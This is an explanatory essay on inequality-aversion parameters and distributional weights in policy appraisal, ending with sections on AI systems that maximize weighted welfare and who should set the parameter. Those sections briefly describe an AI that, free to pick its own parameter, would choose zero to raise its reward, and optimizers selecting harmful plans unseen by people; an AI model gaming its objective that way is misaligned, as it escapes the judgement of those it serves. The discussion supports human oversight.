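Supporters of weighting also deny that the traditional method is neutral. Equitable Growth (2025), an American research organisation, describes weights as a way to overcome a bias against lower-income people in how economists measure a policy's net benefit. Adding up benefits without weights treats a dollar as worth the same to everyone, which amounts to choosing an exponent of zero. Economists who prefer zero therefore need to justify it. The tax argument is their best reason, and a much better one than the belief that a dollar does as much good for a millionaire as for someone who can't pay the rent.

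#### Lives that already have equal value

Weights cause a different problem when the benefit is a reduced risk of death. Agencies usually put the same money value on preventing a death whatever the person's income. If they then apply the income weights, preventing a death among people on half the median income counts seven times as much as preventing one among people on twice the median, a result few supporters of weighting would want.

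This happens because the single value already includes a weight. Suppose people would pay an amount proportional to their income to reduce their own risk, so someone with a quarter of the income would pay a quarter as much. Valuing both risks equally then means multiplying the poorer person's figure by four, which is the weight given by an exponent of 1. Also applying the official weights raises the exponent to 2.4. An analyst therefore has to check how each benefit was valued before weighting it.

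Applying weights also requires data on who gains and who pays. Under the previous version of Circular A-4, issued in 2003, agencies often described distributional effects only in words. Analysts can find out fairly easily who lives near a polluting factory, but it is much harder to determine whether the factory's owners, workers or customers will end up paying for cleaner air. Weighting the benefits but not the costs can be more misleading than using an unweighted total.

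Agencies had little time to solve these problems. The new Circular A-4 began to apply to final regulations at the start of January 2025, and on 31 January President Trump ordered the Office of Management and Budget to revoke it and bring back the 2003 version.

### Using 1 for climate damage and human development

Germany's environment agency uses a value of 1 to weight the damage that greenhouse gases do in countries with different incomes. This value is easy to interpret because equal percentage losses count equally. If climate change reduces a person's income by 10%, the loss counts the same in Germany as in a country with a tenth of Germany's income. Without weights, the loss in the poorer country would count a tenth as much as the loss in Germany. At the American value of 1.4, it would count 2.5 times as much.

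A value of 1 is the lowest that any of these governments has used for weighting, but it still makes a large difference when incomes are far apart. If incomes in one country are a tenth of those in another, a value of 1 multiplies a euro of damage in the poorer country by ten. The Green Book's 1.3 would multiply it by 20, and a value of 2 by 100.

The United Nations Development Programme also uses ε = 1 in its inequality-adjusted Human Development Index. The ordinary index combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income per person. For the adjusted version, the Programme calculates an Atkinson index for each of the three and lowers the country's score on that component by the same proportion. If the Atkinson index for schooling is 0.20, the country keeps 80 per cent of its schooling score.

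The United Nations Development Programme's use of ε = 1 in its Inequality-adjusted Human Development Index is a choice about how much to emphasize people with low levels of income, schooling or length of life. It isn't an estimate of how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises, because it also applies to years of life and years at school. The choice is mathematically convenient because the equally distributed equivalent at ε = 1 is a geometric mean, which the programme also uses to combine the three scores. The programme can take the data for each score from a different survey, but the result doesn't show whether the same people are at the bottom in all three.

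The same ε can mean very different degrees of priority on different scales. An ε of about 11, as in the English health survey, would not be sensible for years of life here. The index covers everyone's age at death, including young children's, and at that value a few early deaths would outweigh everything else.

Many adults have never been to school, and a single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so the programme adds one year to everybody's schooling before calculating the index. Two people with 0 and 12 years of schooling are then counted as having 1 and 13, which gives an Atkinson index of 0.48. If the programme added a tenth of a year instead, the index would be 0.82. In a country where many adults never went to school, the amount added can matter as much as the choice of ε.

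### Atkinson indices in income statistics

The US Census Bureau publishes Atkinson indices for household income at ε = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. For the incomes of 10 and 40 used earlier, these values give indices of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15. LIS, the research centre that collects comparable income data from many countries, publishes indices at 0.5 and 1.

Publishing results for several values is a sensible way to avoid choosing one, but the range still matters. At all three of the Census Bureau's values, a 1 per cent rise in a rich person's income adds more to social welfare than a 1 per cent rise in a poor person's, and a large enough gain to one person can outweigh another's loss of all their income. In 2024, an American agency could use a value of 1.4 to weight the effects of a regulation, while the Census Bureau's inequality tables stopped at 0.75.

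Low values have a practical advantage. Income surveys usually include some households that report no income, and the formula can handle them only when ε is below 1. At ε = 1, a single zero makes the geometric mean zero and the Atkinson index 1, the same value as if one person had all the income. Statisticians can remove the zeros or replace them with small positive numbers, but if they replace them, the index at high values of ε depends heavily on the numbers they choose.

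This reason concerns data quality and does not support a low ε in policy. Someone who uses 0.5 from a statistical table to evaluate a tax reform is deciding how much weight to give poor people with a number suited to surveys in which low incomes are unreliable.

### Weights for severe illness in England

NICE, the body that decides which treatments the health service in England should pay for, gives priority to people with severe illnesses without using ε. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year in full health. Since 2022, it has multiplied a treatment's benefits by 1.2 or 1.7 if the patients would otherwise lose a large part of their remaining healthy life. The higher weight applies if they would lose at least 18 quality-adjusted life years, or at least 95 per cent of those that people of the same age and sex could expect.

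These weights are small compared with those the survey results imply. A patient who will have 5 per cent of normal remaining health gets 1.7 times the weight of someone who will have all of it. Fitting the isoelastic function to this ratio gives an ε of about 0.18, whereas the median in the English experiment that asked people to divide resources between individuals was 3.2.

The comparison is rough, because NICE considers people's remaining health, while the experiment concerned health over a whole life. An 85-year-old who is about to lose nearly all her remaining health can qualify for the higher weight, although she has had more healthy years than most people ever will. A prioritarian who cares about lifetime wellbeing would not regard her as badly off.

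NICE said it set the size of the weights so that the health service would spend about as much as it had under an earlier rule that favoured treatments at the end of life. This budgetary reason doesn't show whether 1.7 is the right amount of priority for the severely ill.

### Estimates and ethical choices

The table shows what the official income values imply for people on half and twice the reference income, which is usually the median.

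| Source of the value | Exponent | Weight at half the reference income | Weight at twice the reference income |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, lowest value | 0.25 | 1.19 | 0.84 |
| US Census Bureau, highest value | 0.75 | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| German climate damage, UN index, UK discounting until October 2026 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Freeman and Groom, recommended | 1.25 | 2.38 | 0.42 |
| Green Book weights, February 2026 | 1.3 | 2.46 | 0.41 |
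| US circulars, 2023 | 1.4 | 2.64 | 0.38 |

The values from 1.25 to 1.4 are so close that choosing between them rarely matters for groups with fairly similar incomes. But their closeness isn't strong evidence that they are right, because they rest on many of the same studies, which share assumptions about how to compare one person's wellbeing with another's.

Hammitt, who thinks the weights have to rest on judgement for this reason, also points out that they should depend on more than income. At the same income, the weight on an older person is probably smaller, partly because she has fewer years left to live. The British and American formulas ignore age and give a high weight to pensioners with low incomes, even those who own their homes and have large savings.

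Calling the exponent an estimate also limits how people can challenge it. If 1.3 measures how fast the benefit of extra money falls as income rises, better data could show that it should be 1.1, and the Treasury would then have to reduce the weight on the poor even if nobody's views about fairness had changed. A minister who thinks the poor deserve more priority than the formula gives them can't object to the estimate on those grounds. She would need a separate weight for priority, which neither the Green Book nor the American circulars provided.

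## Checking whether the ranking of options depends on the value

The official income values are close together, but a choice between 1 and 3 can reverse a decision. How much it matters depends on the options being compared, so before arguing about ε, an evaluator should check whether the argument could affect the decision:

1. Test whether one option beats another at every ε. If it does, drop the worse one.
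2. For each remaining pair, find the switch points, the values of ε at which the two options change places.
3. Compare the switch points with the range of values that the evaluator can defend.

It is best to write down the defensible range of values before calculating any switch points, because someone who already knows that their preferred option ranks first only above 1.8 can easily find reasons to include 2.

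### When no value could matter

The test in step 1 uses the generalized Lorenz curve, which plots the running total of people's levels, from the worst off to the best off, divided by the population size. If one option's curve is never below another's, that option scores at least as high for every ε of zero or more.

Suppose option B gives three people 20, 35 and 50, and option D gives them 18, 36 and 48. The running totals are 20, 55 and 105 for B, and 18, 54 and 102 for D. B's total is higher at every point, so B is better whatever ε is, even though the middle person has slightly less. This is because D becomes B if we give one unit to the poorest person and two to the richest, then move one unit from the middle person to the poorest. The gifts increase social welfare under every isoelastic function, and the transfer never reduces it.

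When the curves don't cross, gifts and transfers of this kind can always turn the option with the lower curve into the one with the higher curve. The test therefore also covers every other increasing concave function, including the Kolm-Pollak form.

Atkinson's 1970 result used the ordinary Lorenz curve, which shows the share of total income held by the poorest 10 per cent, the poorest 20 per cent, and so on. If two of these curves don't cross, the distribution with the higher curve is less unequal on all the standard indices (*Anthony Barnes Atkinson*, British Academy memoir). Atkinson's index therefore ranks the two the same way at every positive ε. But when Atkinson compared actual countries, the ranking changed substantially as he raised ε (Creedy 2021, *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*).

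Lorenz curves often cross. In *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, Schwartz and Winship examined income data that Simon Kuznets had collected for 12 countries around 1950, and found that 50 of the 66 pairs of curves crossed. Britain was more equal than Mexico at any ε, but India was less equal than the United States only when ε was below about 1.75. Above that value, the ranking reversed. The poorest fifth had 7.8 per cent of income in India and 4.8 per cent in the United States, while the richest twentieth had 33.5 per cent in India and 20.4 per cent in the United States. The Atkinson index was 0.30 for India and 0.24 for the United States at ε = 1, and 0.48 for India and 0.61 for the United States at ε = 4.

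These comparisons concern only inequality, because the ordinary Lorenz curve ignores how rich a country is. The generalized curve also includes average income. On Kuznets's figures, the American generalized curve is above the Indian one if average income in the United States was more than about 1.6 times that in India, and it was many times higher. The choice of ε therefore affects which country is judged more unequal, but not which is judged to have the better distribution of income overall.

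Confusing the two questions can produce switch points that don't exist. Creedy gives an example with eight incomes of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000. Raising the 20 to 25 lowers the Atkinson index at low values of ε but raises it when ε is above 3.9. Policies should instead be ranked by the equally distributed equivalent, which also reflects total income. In this example it rises at every ε because one person gains and nobody loses.

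### Finding the switch points

Now suppose there are three options for three people: A (10, 40, 70), B (20, 35, 50) and C (26, 28, 30). A has the highest total and C has the least inequality. The running totals are 10, 50 and 120 for A, 20, 55 and 105 for B, and 26, 54 and 84 for C. Every pair of curves crosses, so the dominance test can't eliminate any option. The table gives the three options' equally distributed equivalents.

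| ε | A (10, 40, 70) | B (20, 35, 50) | C (26, 28, 30) | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 28.0 | A |
| 0.5 | 35.4 | 33.9 | 28.0 | A |
| 1 | 30.4 | 32.7 | 28.0 | B |
| 2 | 21.5 | 30.4 | 27.9 | B |
| 5 | 13.1 | 25.5 | 27.8 | C |

The top-ranked option changes from A to B between 0.5 and 1, and from B to C between 2 and 5. Trying values within those ranges shows that the switches happen at about 0.7, where A and B are both worth 33.4, and about 3.3, where B and C are both worth 27.8.

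The ranking of A and C also reverses, at a value of about 1.24. This doesn't matter while B is available, because B ranks above both at that value. But if B turns out to be illegal or too expensive, the choice between A and C depends on small differences between official values. A ranks higher at the United Nations' value of 1, and C ranks higher at the Green Book's 1.3.

Checking only a very low and a very high value of ε can miss changes in the ranking. For example, (20, 22, 90) has both a higher total and a higher minimum than (19, 45, 60), and it wins at ε = 0 and ε = 10. But (19, 45, 60) wins at every value between about 0.4 and 8.6, so an analyst who tried only 0 and 10 would wrongly conclude that ε makes no difference.

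Crossing curves don't guarantee a switch either. The curves for (20, 30, 60) and (19, 34, 50) cross, yet the first option ranks higher at every ε. The crossing means only that some concave function ranks the second higher, and here no isoelastic function does. Atkinson (2008), in *More on the measurement of inequality*, written in 1973, examined which distributions can still be ranked when their Lorenz curves cross. He used third-order dominance, a weaker test that also assumes a given transfer matters more when it is made lower in the distribution.

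To limit the search for switch points between two options of equal population, the analyst can list the levels from both in order, leaving out any they share, and label each with its option. The number of switch points is at most one less than the number of times the label changes. For B and C the order is B, C, C, C, B, B. The label changes twice, so there is at most one switch point, and the analyst can stop looking after finding it.

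If a policy makes small changes to the incomes of just two groups, no search is needed. When the richer group bears the cost and the poorer group gets the benefit,

switch point = ln(cost / benefit) / ln(r/p)

The hypothetical regulation used earlier to illustrate the American weights cost households on twice the median income $100 million and gave households on half the median $40 million. Its switch point is ln 2.5 / ln 4, or 0.66, so its weighted benefits exceed its weighted costs under every official weight based on an exponent of 1 or more.

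### Comparing them with a defensible range

If the levels in the three-option example are incomes, B is a fairly safe choice. The estimates Del Campo and colleagues collected from domestic policies are mostly between 1 and 2, and B ranks first throughout that range. C ranks first only above 3.3, and they found very little support for values above 3. Someone who takes the low values estimated from foreign aid seriously might still prefer A.

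When a defensible range contains a switch point, an evaluator can use the equivalents to compare the losses from choosing the wrong option. Suppose they can't rule out any value from 0.5 to 2. Choosing B loses 1.5 units per person compared with A if the right value is 0.5, while choosing A loses 8.9 compared with B if the right value is 2. B risks a smaller loss, and the evaluator can see this without settling on a value.

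#### A screening programme

Robson and colleagues applied their survey result to an earlier appraisal by Asaria, Griffin and colleagues (2015) of England's bowel cancer screening programme. The health service could spend a fixed budget on reminders for everyone or on reminders targeted at the most deprived people. Reminding everyone produced more health in total, with 4,000 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 people compared with 3,850 for the targeted reminders.

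The targeted reminder ranked above the universal one only when ε exceeded 8. At the survey's median of 10.95, the targeted reminder raised the equally distributed equivalent by 3,310 and the universal one raised it by 3,260. The targeted reminder also ranked higher under the Kolm-Pollak form, where the survey median of 0.15 per year exceeded the switch point of 0.12.

This result does not clearly favor targeting, although it appears to. The median respondent's answers show only that their ε was above about 7.4, so it could still be below 8. The experiment in which people divided resources between individuals gave a median of 3.2, and at that value the universal reminder ranks higher.

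Expressing the switch point as a weight would help decision makers, who can judge whether a weight is too large without having an opinion about exponents. For groups with 62 and 74 healthy years, an ε of 8 makes an extra healthy year for the worse-off group count about 4.1 times as much as one for the better-off group.

#### The social cost of carbon

An estimate of the social cost of carbon is the most it is worth paying to avoid a ton of emissions. If a change in ε raises the estimate from $50 to $100, policies that cost between $50 and $100 a ton become worth adopting, and the conclusions about other policies don't change.

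A higher ε can move the estimate in either direction. When it applies between generations, it usually lowers the estimate because future people are richer in the models. In *Simple Rules for Climate Policy and Integrated Assessment*, raising aversion to inequality between generations from 1.45 to 2 reduces the optimal carbon price from roughly $44 to $28 per ton of carbon and raises peak warming to 3.2 °C.

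Aversion to inequality between regions usually has the opposite effect when a rich country pays, raising the social cost of carbon, as Anthoff and Emmerling found from an American perspective. From a poor region's perspective, the weights lower the social cost of carbon because each dollar that region gives up counts for more.

Anthoff and Emmerling also work out what happens when incomes within a region are unequal. If climate damage takes the same percentage of everyone's income, and one parameter covers both regions and time, inequality within a region multiplies the weight on its damage by

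(1 − Atkinson index)^(1−ε)

At ε = 1 the multiplier equals 1, so inequality within the region makes no difference. At ε = 2, an Atkinson index of 0.4 multiplies the damage by about 1.7. The formula assumes that incomes follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of income follows a bell curve.

*Priority for the Worse Off and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Adler, Anthoff and colleagues, 2017) compares a utilitarian function that discounts future wellbeing by 1 per cent a year with a prioritarian one that doesn't discount it. In the prioritarian function, ε for wellbeing is 1 and zero wellbeing is set at an annual consumption of $500. As η, the elasticity of marginal utility, varied, the cost to Americans of a ton of carbon dioxide ranged from $300 to $2,300 under the utilitarian function and from $1,600 to $3,600 under the prioritarian one.

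A policy costing Americans $200 a ton therefore passes under both functions at every η in that comparison. A policy costing $1,000 a ton always passes under the prioritarian function, but passes under the utilitarian function only at some values of η. The two functions also differ in whether they discount the future, so these figures don't isolate the effect of ε. Adler and colleagues show that a higher ε can raise or lower the estimate when Americans pay. When Africans pay, a higher ε always lowers it, because present-day Africa is poorer in the model than any future region.

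Dennig, Budolfson and colleagues, in *Inequality, climate impacts on the future poor, and carbon prices* (2015), kept η at 2 and varied how damage was distributed among income fifths within each region of a standard climate model. If damage was proportional to income, the optimal carbon price was very similar to that in a model without inequality inside regions. If damage was inversely proportional to income, the price rose to about the level that the same model produces with the much lower discounting of the Stern Review, a 2006 British report that called for urgent action.

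Del Campo and colleagues cite this result as evidence that the choice of inequality aversion can matter as much as the choice of discount rate. The result doesn't quite show that, because the main comparison held inequality aversion fixed. But the two are connected, as a small example from Dennig and colleagues shows. In it, two people have incomes of 4,000 and 40,000, and climate change destroys 5 per cent of their combined income.

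| How the damage falls | Loss to the poorer person | Loss to the richer person | Fall in equivalent at ε = 0 | At ε = 1 | At ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to income | 200 | 2,000 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Equally | 1,100 | 1,100 | 5% | 16% | 26% |
| In inverse proportion to income | 2,000 | 200 | 5% | 29% | 48% |

If damage is assumed to be proportional, changing ε doesn't affect the result, so an analyst who varies ε under that assumption may wrongly conclude that the result is robust. When ε = 0, the result doesn't depend on who bears the damage.

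The parameter also affects who should pay for cutting emissions. In *Persistent inequality in economically optimal climate policies*, when inequality aversion is zero, countries spend 0.2 percentage points more of their national income on cutting emissions for every $10,000 less they have in income per person. At 1.45, they spend 0.6 points less. At the default value of 0.5, countries at different income levels spend roughly similar shares of their income. Two evaluators could therefore agree on a global emissions target and still disagree about whether poor countries should make the larger sacrifice.

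### What goes wrong at high values

A high ε gives strong priority to the worst off, but it also gives strong priority to whoever the data *say* is worst off. If a person's recorded level is wrong by 1 per cent, the equivalent changes by approximately this fraction of 1 per cent:

xᵢ^(1−ε) / sum of all the xⱼ^(1−ε)

For the poorest person in B, the fraction is 19 per cent at ε = 0, 33 per cent at ε = 1, 51 per cent at ε = 2 and 88 per cent at ε = 5, so at ε = 5 the score depends mostly on that person.

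Suppose a clerk drops a digit and records that person's 20 as 2.

| ε | B measured correctly | B with the error | Fall | Best option with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 17% | A |
| 0.5 | 33.9 | 23.0 | 32% | A |
| 1 | 32.7 | 15.2 | 54% | A |
| 2 | 30.4 | 5.5 | 82% | C |
| 5 | 25.5 | 2.6 | 90% | C |

B should have ranked first at ε = 1 and ε = 2, but now it doesn't rank first at any value. Its recorded curve lies entirely below A's, so an analyst would discard it at the first step.

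Smaller errors can also change the choice. If the clerk records 18 instead of 20, a 10 per cent error in one person's income, the switch point between A and B moves from 0.70 to 0.84, and the one between B and C moves from 3.3 to 2.4. An evaluator with ε = 3 would then choose C instead of B.

A large sample limits the effect of one very low income at moderate values of ε but not at high ones. In a survey of 10,000 people who all have incomes of 20,000, misrecording one income as 200 lowers the equivalent by 0.05 per cent at ε = 1, 1 per cent at ε = 2, 29 per cent at ε = 3 and 90 per cent at ε = 5. If ε is 1 or more, any option that includes a zero income has an equivalent of zero, so two such options tie even if everyone else is rich in one and destitute in the other.

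When the function uses wellbeing instead of income, small data errors can greatly change the priority weights near the income assigned zero wellbeing, rather than near zero income. With logarithmic utility and a zero at $500, a person on $510 has wellbeing of about 0.020. If the survey records her income as $505, her measured wellbeing is about 0.010. This 1 per cent error halves her measured wellbeing, which quadruples the priority on helping her at ε = 2.

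Even when a survey records incomes perfectly, sampling error remains, because the lowest incomes depend on who happened to be surveyed. Creedy gives formulas for the standard errors of the Atkinson index and the equivalent, and notes that researchers seldom report these errors. For a lognormal distribution with a Gini coefficient of about 0.43 and a sample of 10,000, the standard error of the equivalent is about 0.9 per cent at ε = 0, 0.8 per cent at ε = 1 and 0.9 per cent at ε = 2. It rises to 1.7 per cent at ε = 3, 6 per cent at ε = 4 and 42 per cent at ε = 5, where the approximation behind the formula is also unreliable. Sampling error is therefore a good reason to distrust a value of 5 when it is applied to income, but it gives little reason to avoid a value of 2.

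### Remedies and their costs

An analyst can start by recalculating the switch points without the lowest 1 per cent of observations. If the switch points hardly move, errors at the bottom probably don't matter. If they move a lot, the analyst has to check whether those observations are real. Dropping the observations permanently is much harder to justify, since some may belong to the people a prioritarian wants to prioritise.

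Another common fix is to set a floor and raise every level below it to the floor. The floor has to apply to all the options, and it can introduce an error. For example, a floor of 15 raises the poorest person in A from 10 to 15, which raises A's equivalent at ε = 1 from 30.4 to 34.8. A then ranks above B, even if B's figures are correct. A floor also gives no value to help that leaves the recipient below it.

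Averaging each person's income over several years removes many misleadingly low incomes, such as a self-employed person's one bad year. Using consumption instead of income has a similar effect, because people can draw on savings when their income drops. Both need data that many surveys don't collect. Averages for whole groups are easier to get and much less noisy, but they hide the poorest people inside each group.

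The Kolm-Pollak form keeps the weights finite at zero. Suppose the evaluator sets k so that someone on 10,000 gets eight times the weight of someone on 20,000, the same ratio as at ε = 3. In the survey with one false income of 200, the person recorded at 200 gets about 61 times the weight of each other person, instead of a million times, and the equivalent falls by 0.15 per cent instead of 29 per cent. But the same k gives someone on 50,000 almost 33,000 times the weight of someone on 100,000, which few evaluators would accept to limit the effect of a typing error.

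## Who should set the value when an AI system maximizes the weighted total

An analyst who compares three options can check whether the winner makes sense. Software that maximizes the function may make thousands of choices a day with the same ε, and nobody looks at most of them. If ε is wrong, every copy of the program makes the same mistake, whereas officials who each weigh rich against poor in their own way make different mistakes, some of which cancel out.

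Survey respondents also judge only a few distributions that a researcher has written down, whereas a program searching for the highest score may consider any distribution it can bring about. Layard and Oparina, for example, estimated an ε of 0.48 for life satisfaction from respondents who rated the importance of raising people by one point and were never asked to make anyone worse off. But that ε also determines when gains to some people justify harm to others. If everyone is at 5, raising one person to 10 is enough to justify pushing another down to 1.7. Raising two people to 10 justifies pushing a third down to 0.1, and raising three justifies pushing a fourth to 0. A minister using the same ε would probably never think of such a plan, but a program will choose it if it is possible and nothing else scores higher.

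### Where software already uses the parameter

Engineers often use Atkinson's formula to divide a communication network's limited capacity among users. They call it α-fairness and write α instead of ε. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that they call a value of 1 "proportional fairness".

*Achieving α-Fairness in Clustered Cell-Free Networking* (2026) divides a simulated network of 20 users and 40 base stations into five parts, using inequality-aversion values of 1, 5, 10 and infinity. Higher values left fewer parts with almost no capacity and reduced average capacity only modestly. A value of 10 would be extreme for income, but engineers can try several values and keep the one whose results they like. This method is reasonable when a bad choice means slow downloads and someone can change it the next day.

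Some designs, such as the one in *Joint Optimization of User Association and Resource Allocation for Load Balancing* (2025), go further and give each user a separate α, so that the network can treat users differently. This gives up anonymity and makes the result depend on the unit of speed. Suppose two users both have a speed of 4, one with an α of 0.5 and the other with an α of 2. Their weights are 1/2 and 1/16, so the first user has eight times the priority. If the engineer switches to a unit sixteen times as large, both speeds become 0.25, the weights become 2 and 16, and the second user has eight times the priority.

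The parameter also appears in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. When actions affect several groups, each group can have its own reward, and a social welfare function combines them. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, combine the rewards using the equally distributed equivalent, writing p for 1−ε. They point out that small changes in p can change the resulting policy dramatically, yet much of the research takes the value as given. Other researchers use rank weights instead, as in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

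Two engineers who agree on ε can still build systems that make different choices, because they must also decide whether to average over chance before or after accounting for inequality. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two people gets 10 and which gets 40. At ε = 1, calculating the equally distributed equivalent for each result and then averaging gives 20. Averaging what each person can expect first gives 25, because both expect 25 and there is no inequality between them. Kim and colleagues say that the first method suits a system whose single run matters, and the second suits one that runs many times so that rewards accumulate.

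Developers also train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and different groups of users prefer different answers. Kim and colleagues list training methods that combine the groups' scores using ε = 1, using an adjustable α, or by considering only the least satisfied group. The weights again depend on where the scale's zero is set. If the scores come from comparisons between answers, adding 10 to every score changes the weights without changing any comparison. At ε = 1, a group with a score of 1 has four times the weight of a group with a score of 4, but only 1.27 times the weight after 10 is added to both scores.

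### What language models do when nobody gives them a value

A language model that divides a budget trades total benefit against equality even if its instructions don't specify ε. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off in 20 models. Each model handed out tasks over about 100 rounds to 12 smaller language models, which stood in for people looking for work. Getting a task counted as a benefit, and some recipients were much better at the tasks than others. Fairness was one minus the Gini index of the number of tasks per recipient. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to their cost.

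The models' fairness ranged from 0.42 to 0.64, whereas assigning tasks at random gave 0.82. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models have a strong utilitarian tendency, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the models were also inefficient. None reached an efficiency of 70, while a simple rule that favoured the recipients with the best returns scored 122. Another simple rule gave each task to whoever had received the fewest. It had a fairness of 0.96 and an efficiency of 39, both higher than Grok 4's. When a model does worse than a simple rule on both measures, its choices aren't evidence of a low ε, because no trade-off between fairness and efficiency would justify them. Some models did poorly partly because they relied on the recipients' initial ratings and gave too little weight to their actual performance.

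The results also changed with the instructions. When Shi and colleagues limited DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening penalties for inequality raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23 and cut its efficiency by about a quarter. These models are more than a year old and newer ones may behave differently, but anyone who infers ε from a model's choices should check whether the estimate changes with the wording.

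*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models mostly chose efficient allocations, even when these were very unequal, and that human respondents did not. In the medical dilemmas of *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), however, all 11 models favoured justice over the other principles of medical ethics, such as patients' autonomy and benefit, with win rates of 57 to 70 per cent. The same model might favour the fair option when a written dilemma makes fairness the issue, and still give most of the work to the best performers.

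Researchers disagree about how steady these tendencies are. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany, and found that their preferences were stable but not very sensitive to the country. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) reports that a model gave inconsistent answers to two similar prompts about library funding, first calling it justifiable to favour small rural branches, then calling the choice a dilemma and saying that funding busy branches might do more good. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates a separate set of preferences, including a weight on inequality, for every combination of a model and the persona it has been told to adopt. If a model's weights differ much between personas, it makes little sense to treat the model as having a single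 level of inequality aversion.

### Seven candidates

The model itself is the least suitable candidate, although a capable model could consider more arguments than any survey respondent and has no income of its own to protect. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that delegating an allocation to a model also delegates authority to its preferences, which came from training that nobody designed to settle questions of distribution. Also, the equally distributed equivalent of any unequal distribution falls as ε rises, so a system that earns reward for a high equivalent and may choose its own ε will choose zero.

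Developers are better placed to see such problems, because they know how the system searches and can test it before release. They also can't avoid choosing a value, since a program that adds up benefits without weighting them already uses ε = 0. However, they have no public authority to decide how much a poor person's gain should count, and they may sell the same product in fifty countries. They also have a commercial reason to prefer a low value if customers judge the product by total output.

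The agency that uses the system knows what its data measure and how far to trust the lowest figures, which matters a great deal when ε is high. But it lacks the authority to set ε. Matthew Adler, interviewed in *What Public Policy Can Be* (Abrahamson and Jitendranath 2023), thinks many people would find it legally problematic for an unelected civil servant to apply whichever social welfare function she likes. He would leave that choice to legislators or an elected president. An agency that buys software with a built-in ε is also choosing a social welfare function, perhaps without noticing.

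This is the main argument for having an elected government set the value, since voters can remove the government if they object. But Adler distinguishes having the legal authority to set the value from being right about it. He says that if everyone else in his country were utilitarian, he would have no democratic obligation to stop being a prioritarian. A majority can also choose a low ε because it doesn't want to pay for a poor minority. Elected governments also change their minds. The American distributional weights, for example, lasted less than fifteen months.

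An expert panel can offer more continuity. Freeman and Groom checked their welfare formula for the discount rate against other evidence, which they call triangulation, and they warn against taking the formula "too literally". Their case for triangulation is persuasive because each method of estimating ε has different faults. But someone has to decide how much each kind of evidence should count, and economists have no special expertise in how much priority poor people deserve. Layard and Oparina call the degree of priority "an ethical question, to which there is no scientific answer". In the British case, the panel only advised and ministers decided, which answers much of this objection.

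Layard and Oparina would use the public's median. They argue that public spending should reflect the population's values, and they appeal to the idea that the median voter's view should be decisive. They found no significant differences between the four UK nations, which suggests that one parameter value could be used for the whole country.

The public's median is harder to determine. The estimate of 0.48 excludes ratings of zero, which have no logarithm, and the first step, which was fixed at 100. Including the zeros lowers it to 0.42, and including the first step instead lowers it to 0.39. The median is 0.55 for adults under 35 and 0.36 for those aged 55 and over, so it will shift as the population ages or as younger people's views become more common. The gambles in the study by Cooper and colleagues gave much higher values. Survey designers therefore have a large influence on the result,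 even if the public has the final word.

Finally, one could ask the people the system affects. Kim and colleagues tested their method on an Indian health programme for mothers and children, in which health workers can phone only a limited number of participants each week. The participants know better than a national sample how much a missed call matters, and they have to live with the result. But each also has a reason to favour the value that gets her a call. People also may not have a settled view to report. Researchers who collected opinions for automated kidney allocation found that individual answers were diverse and unstable, according to *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026).

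Cooper and colleagues discuss using public preferences in AI. Most of their participants were more cautious with other people's lives than with their own, so they suggest that AI systems deciding for large populations should be more precautionary. They also think such systems might be easier to design because these preferences weren't linked to political views. But a system's recommendations will differ greatly depending on whether its designer treats the participants' caution as a genuine preference or as a bias to correct. Cooper and colleagues want firm limits, such as human rights, that no total can override. They add that a system that needs these numbers shouldn't operate without human supervision, "certainly not at the present time, and perhaps never".

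Several parties should probably share the job. An elected government has the strongest claim to set the value or a range of values, using surveys and expert advice as evidence. The agency can then check that the value suits its data, and the developer can make ε a visible setting. The people affected should be able to challenge the results, even if they don't choose the value.

### Combining people's values

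If many people help choose ε, someone has to combine their answers, and the method can determine whom the AI system helps. In Layard and Oparina's survey, a few very high answers pulled the mean above the median, to 0.62. Suppose the system can raise either 100 people from 2 to 3 on the life satisfaction scale or 230 people from 9 to 10. Using the survey's answers, it would help the 230 if it took the median and the 100 if it took the mean. The mean is also unusable if even one person gives absolute priority to the worst off, because that person's ε is infinite.

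Averaging people's parameters is different from averaging their judgements of the options. In this example, two people with an ε of 0.5 and a third with an ε of 10 judge the three earlier options, A (10, 40, 70), B (20, 35, 50) and C (26, 28, 30). The table shows the equally distributed equivalents.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person with ε = 0.5 | 35.4 | 33.9 | 28.0 |
| The person with ε = 10 | 11.3 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
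| Average of the three people | 27.4 | 30.1 | 27.8 |

If the three vote, A wins by two to one. If they average their equivalents, B wins. If they average their parameters, they get 3.67, and a program with that value picks C, which is hard to defend because two of the three people rank it last. B is a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last.

Averaging equivalents works here because they are all in the same unit. Averaging the raw isoelastic scores would give the person with ε = 10 practically no influence. That person's scores are all smaller than a billionth, whereas the scores of A and B differ by about 0.8 for each person with ε = 0.5.

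Cooper and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling each participant's curve so that everyone's scores varied equally across the actual UK distribution of life satisfaction, which they compare to giving everyone equal voting power. The result still depended on the choice of average. The UK distribution was as good as everyone having a life satisfaction of 5.69 under the median curve, but 6.53 under the mean curve. The mean reflects how strongly people feel but depends on the distribution used for the rescaling, while the median avoids that dependence but ignores strength of feeling.

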